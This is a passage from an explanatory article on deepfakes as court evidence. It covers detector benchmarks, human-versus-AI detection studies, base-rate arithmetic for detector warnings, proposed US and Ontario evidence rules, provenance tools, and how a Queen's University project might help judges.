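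Claims like this one may be the more common problem for now. Emily Hazlett, a Toronto litigator, told Mach that Canada's few deepfake cases have mostly been criminal ones in which a party called credible evidence fake. As of late October 2026, no reported civil ruling in Canada had dealt with an attempt to use a deepfake. The AI Justice Atlas refers to "numerous" criminal cases about deepfakes, which fits Hazlett's account if most of them involve accusations that evidence was faked. The lack of civil cases does not reassure Hazlett much, because a successful deepfake would go undetected.

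In 2025, a California court dismissed a lawsuit, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, after concluding that the plaintiffs had submitted evidence that AI appeared to have created or altered. The people in the videos showed little expression in their voices or faces. Judges can't rely on finding such signs in the output of newer generators.

Lawyers use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a dishonest party gains when people generally distrust recordings. Maura Grossman, a computer science professor at the University of Waterloo who also teaches law, expected courts to see it before deepfakes, according to Thomson Reuters. One response is to require evidence from a party who claims that a recording is fake. In *Huang v. Tesla*, another California court rejected a vague claim that a video might be a deepfake.

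### A committee that could not agree

Grossman also co-directs a project with Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto that is the closest existing attempt to build what Queen's is proposing. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) awarded their team $700,000 over two years, according to *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* (Brooks, 2025). The money comes from a research program of the federal government's Canadian AI Safety Institute. The team includes Karen Eltis, who co-wrote the Canadian Judicial Council's 2024 guidelines on AI.

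The team wants to give courts and people without lawyers a free, open-source tool for identifying suspicious material. Hiring an expert for every disputed item would be slow and expensive, and Grossman considers commercial detectors opaque and largely unreliable. She told paNOW, a Canadian news site, that they often produce false positives and are biased against people whose first language is not English. The bias presumably affects detectors of AI-written text, which the project also covers.

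At the launch, Grossman told Brooks that courts need a tool that "knows when it's not sure about its output". She thought even a tool that got 50, 60 or 70 per cent of the way to ruling out synthetic material would be a great help.

The team has since built a system in which several detection algorithms vote on whether AI generated an item. Voting can improve accuracy when the algorithms make different mistakes. Suppose three algorithms each judge 80 per cent of items correctly. The majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time if their mistakes are unrelated, but only 80 per cent of the time, the same as a single algorithm, if they all fail on the same items.

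Grossman has tried the system twice in real-life situations, and both times the algorithms agreed too little to be helpful, according to CityNews' *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is 'challenging'* (2026). In the October 30 interview, she called the task "almost daunting" and said the team had become less confident that a single tool would be the answer. The team plans to keep building over the next year, with input from police and policymakers.

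Two attempts are little evidence of how often the committee will fail. The tool also did part of what Grossman had asked for, since a split vote shows uncertainty. A split vote is better for a judge than a confident wrong answer, but it doesn't help the judge decide the case.

### What happens to a file before trial

Grossman blames part of the difficulty on how people share files. Social media platforms compress an image and usually remove its metadata. If someone is sued over a post three years later, the original may be gone, and the court will see only a changed copy. Emailing a file to one person who sends it to six others can change it further.

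Compression saves space by discarding fine detail that people hardly notice. Many detectors look for traces of a generator in that detail, and compression can erase them. It can also add patterns to a real photograph that a detector may mistake for tampering. A detector that does well on clean files in a lab may therefore miss fakes and flag real photographs when the files have been copied and compressed repeatedly.

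Metadata could show that a phone took the photograph on the day the customer claims, but missing metadata doesn't suggest a fake, because honest people also send pictures through messaging apps that remove it. A tool that treated missing metadata as suspicious would flag a great deal of real evidence.

The CIFAR team has measured how existing detectors perform on pictures like those that courts receive. *A Benchmark & Dataset for Detecting AI-Manipulated Visual Evidence*, a 2026 conference paper by McConvey, Ebrahimi and colleagues, uses 720 authentic images from surveillance cameras, dashboard cameras and consumer photographs, along with 785 fakes, most of them made with current image generators. Some fakes changed the weather or lighting, and others added or removed something important, such as a person or visible damage. Another 135 were entirely invented.

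The team ran four public detectors with DetectZoo, its own toolkit for testing detectors of AI-generated text, audio and images, which Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues (2026), in *DetectZoo*, describe. None of the four had any extra training on these pictures:

| Detector | Fakes caught | Real images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| D3 | 46.9% | 22.4% |
| UnivFD | 33.6% | 16.8% |
| DRCT | 23.8% | 14.1% |
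| CNNSpot | 0.3% | 0.3% |

D3, the best of the detectors, missed more than half of the fakes and wrongly flagged more than a fifth of the real images. It did worst on dashboard-camera pictures. Given one real and one fake, it would rate the fake as more suspicious only 55 per cent of the time, only slightly better than chance. It also missed images that a person had carefully refined in Photoshop, so a determined forger could probably evade it.

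Training on such pictures would probably improve these results, at least until newer image generators appear. Grossman's committee may also include better detectors than these. The figures cover only still images, so they don't show how well detectors handle sound and movement in video.

### People and chatbots make different mistakes

A court could also ask a general AI model whether a photograph is real. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) compared four such models with 136 people who had no forensic training. The test used 200 real photographs of subjects typical of small civil disputes, such as damaged goods, dented cars and receipts. Six image generators each produced a copy of every photograph from a written description, making 1,200 fakes.

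| | People | Average of four AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs wrongly called fake | 35.8% | 0% |
| Fakes caught, all generators | 65.4% | 44.1% |
| Fakes caught, Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% |
| Fakes caught, Gemini 3 Pro Image | 48.5% | 5.9% |

The four AI models, which included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, never rejected a real photograph, but they accepted nearly every fake from Google's best generator. People did about as well on those fakes as they would have by guessing. The models are now about a year old, and newer ones may do better, although the generators have improved too.

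The models were also overconfident. GPT-5.1 was right in only 29 per cent of cases where it reported the highest confidence. People's confidence was a better guide to their accuracy, which matters because judges routinely consider how sure a witness is.

These results point to a danger in voting that is the opposite of Grossman's problem. All four models missed the same 38.8 per cent of fakes. Tan and colleagues calculate that the figure would have been only about 10 per cent if the models' mistakes had been unrelated. Part of the overlap is because some generators are much harder to detect than others. But a judge who saw all four models call a photograph real would probably find that persuasive, and would often be wrong about a good fake.

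People noticed things the models missed. One fake showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes. A participant rejected it because nobody would serve burnt toast that way, while all four models confidently called it real. But people also called 51 per cent of the real receipts fake, often because of creases and uneven edges that paper receipts normally have.

Combining people with models should therefore help more than adding another model. But the majority of people and the majority of models were both wrong on 15 per cent of the images. Judges can also compare a photograph with testimony and other exhibits, so they might do better than the participants. They might also do worse, because the participants knew some of the pictures were fake.

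Tan and colleagues also ran UnivFD, which had caught a third of the fakes in the CIFAR team's test, and it caught none of their 1,200. The two tests used different pictures and may have used different settings. A court should be wary of an error rate that a developer measured on a different kind of image from the one in evidence.

### What a warning is worth

Even a much better detector can produce mostly false alarms if fakes are rare. In this invented example, parties dispute 10,000 items of evidence, of which 2 per cent are fake. The detector catches 90 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the real items:

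| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Real | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| All items | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Of the 670 flagged items, 180 (about 27 per cent) are fake. A judge who threw out every flagged item would exclude 490 genuine items along with the 180 fakes. The flag is still useful because it raises the chance that an item is fake from 2 to 27 per cent, which may justify asking for the original file or hiring an expert. But 27 per cent falls well short of the civil standard of proof, which requires a fact to be more likely than not.

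Only 20 of the 9,330 items that the detector passed are fake, about 0.2 per cent. A detector this good would therefore be more reliable when it passes an item than when it flags one as fake.

The result is far worse with the rates D3 achieved in the CIFAR team's test. D3 would flag 94 of the 200 fakes and about 2,195 of the real items. Only 4 per cent of the flagged items would be fake, so the warning would be almost useless to the judge.

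The answer also depends heavily on the share of disputed items that are fake. If it were 25 per cent instead of 2, a flag from the hypothetical detector would be right about 86 per cent of the time. Nobody knows the real share, and it will change with the parties' behaviour. If more parties start calling genuine recordings fake, the share of fakes among disputed items will fall, and a flag will be less likely to be right.

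### Checklists for judges and proposed rules

The Canadian Judicial Council's October 2026 guidance on digital media evidence applies when someone alleges or suspects that AI created or altered an item. According to Mach, it contains checklists for evaluating three kinds of AI evidence, which it calls acknowledged, unacknowledged and indirect.

Evidence is acknowledged when the party presenting it discloses the use of AI. Thomson Reuters reports that in *State of Washington v. Puloka*, an American court excluded an AI-enhanced video because it was not reliable enough. According to another Thomson Reuters article, judges should mainly consider the validity, reliability and bias of acknowledged evidence. Unacknowledged evidence includes deepfakes that a party passes off as real, so the main question is whether the evidence is authentic. Indirect evidence presumably covers material that AI contributed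 to in the background, such as an expert's report that relies on an AI analysis.

A deepfake detector's report is itself a kind of acknowledged AI evidence. A court that applied the same questions to the detector would have to ask for its error rates on similar images, and the results so far would give the court good reason to refuse the report. The Law Commission of Ontario lists related questions that remain open in criminal cases, including whether AI output counts as expert evidence or novel scientific evidence, and how both sides can get fair access to experts.

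The National Center for State Courts offers American judges similar help. It publishes short "bench cards" with questions to ask about both acknowledged and unacknowledged AI-generated evidence, including *Evaluating acknowledged AI-generated evidence*. Judges can use checklists immediately, without new legislation or software, but checklists cannot supply an original file that no longer exists.

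US federal courts may also get a new rule on machine-generated evidence. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, and public comment closed in February 2026. If a party offered machine-generated evidence that would normally need an expert, but had no expert to present it, the evidence would have to meet the same reliability test as expert testimony. This would cover many reports from deepfake detectors. The rule can't take effect before December 2027, even if it passes every remaining stage.

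The judiciary's evidence committee drafted a separate Rule 901(c) for deepfakes that a party presents as real, which Rule 707 would not cover. In 2025 the committee kept the draft in reserve instead of publishing it for comment. Under the draft, a party who alleges that AI fabricated an item would first have to present enough evidence to support that finding. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. Grossman and Paul Grimm, a retired US judge, have proposed their own rule changes, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Courts at the Crossroads*.

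In Ontario, a subcommittee of the Civil Rules Committee is exploring amendments that would help litigants challenge evidence they believe is AI-generated or AI-modified. A two-step rule like the American draft would discourage claims such as the one in *Medow*, because the accused would have needed some evidence of tampering before the prosecution had to respond. The rule would be harder on a person without a lawyer who faces a real deepfake and can't afford an expert.

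A free detector could help that person meet the first requirement. But if courts let a detector's flag alone meet it, a detector like D3 would also support the accusation against more than a fifth of genuine images. Dishonest parties could run several detectors and show the court only the result they wanted. A rule that accepts detector results should therefore require parties to disclose every detector they tried.

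### Detectors, proof of origin or new law

Given these error rates, proving where an item came from looks more promising than finding signs of AI in it. Two main technologies exist for this. A camera or editing program can attach a cryptographic record of a file's origin and changes, for example under the C2PA Content Credentials standard. An AI image generator can also hide a watermark in its images, as Google does with SynthID.

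In 2024 Grossman called watermarking the most promising solution for the time being, according to National Magazine, although she noted that some devices would not support it. Tan and colleagues write that people can also run open-weight generators that add no watermark, or remove one by having a second model slightly repaint the image. A picture without a watermark may therefore still be fake.

A record of origin works best when an institution controls the camera. Police forces could buy body cameras that sign each recording as they make it, and a court could then check whether anyone had changed the file. Such a check would have given the judge in *Medow* a more direct answer than any detector could have.

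The same requirement would be unfair to a tenant who has an old phone and relies on a photograph of mould that a neighbour sent through a messaging app. If courts demanded a signed original, they would exclude many genuine pictures from the people least able to replace them. Courts could reasonably expect police and large companies to prove origin by technical means, while accepting testimony and other supporting evidence from everyone else.

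Changes in law could also help before a dispute reaches court. Grossman now thinks detection will need support from regulation and public education, and suggests that the law should perhaps prohibit some kinds of content. A ban might make it harder for an angry spouse or customer to produce a convincing fake, though it would not stop a determined forger. A duty to keep the original file once a dispute begins would be less burdensome, and courts already expect parties to preserve relevant documents.

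Better detectors are still worth funding, because many files will never have a reliable record of origin. For now, courts should use detectors to decide which items need a closer look. Courts should not rely on a detector's result alone to settle whether an item is real.

### What Queen's could add

The Queen's team would gain little by building another detector from scratch. CIFAR is spending an average of $350,000 a year on its project, about three and a half times the annual value of Dahan's entire grant, which also has to pay for drafting and consistency tools. The CIFAR team's images, code and test results are public, so Queen's could build on them. No one appears on both projects' published lists of leading researchers, and the projects have not announced a partnership.

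Queen's has more to offer on the link between a technical result and a legal decision. A reasoning flow could guide a judge or lawyer through the questions in a sensible order. For the photograph of the tiles, it might have these steps:

1. Ask who took the photograph, when, and on what device.
2. Ask for the original file, and record why it is missing if nobody has it.
3. Check any metadata and record of origin, without treating their absence as a sign of forgery.
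4. Ask the contractor which part of the photograph is false and what supports that claim.
5. Compare the photograph with the other evidence, such as the contractor's own pictures or an inspection of the tiles.
6. If doubt remains, run the detectors and show every result with its error rate on similar images.
7. Leave the finding on authenticity, and the reasons for it, to the judge.

In this case the fifth step would probably settle the matter, since someone could inspect the bathroom. Putting the detectors near the end should keep a doubtful score from influencing how the judge reads everything after it. The flow should also report when the detectors disagree, because merging conflicting results into a single percentage would hide the most useful information from the judge.

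The court would also have to decide who runs the detectors. Judges normally can't collect evidence privately, so if a judge ran the tool, both parties would need to see the result and have a chance to answer it. Grossman expects someone will still have to testify about why they reached their conclusion. Free software would not remove the cost of that testimony, though it could reduce the number of items that need an expert.

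OpenJustice would handle both evidence and drafting, which creates a further risk. A flag on the photograph could go straight into a draft decision as a finding that the customer faked it. As with the repair cost, the designer could make the program wait until the judge enters a finding on whether the photograph is authentic.

Queen's also has more time, since Dahan's grant runs until about 2031 and the two-year CIFAR project ends in late 2027. Any detector will need regular testing against new generators during those years. The Queen's team could take over that testing and add the kinds of files its partner courts receive, including forwarded copies and recordings in French and Cantonese. It would need both real and fake examples of each, because a court has to know how often a tool flags real evidence as fake as well as how many forgeries it catches.
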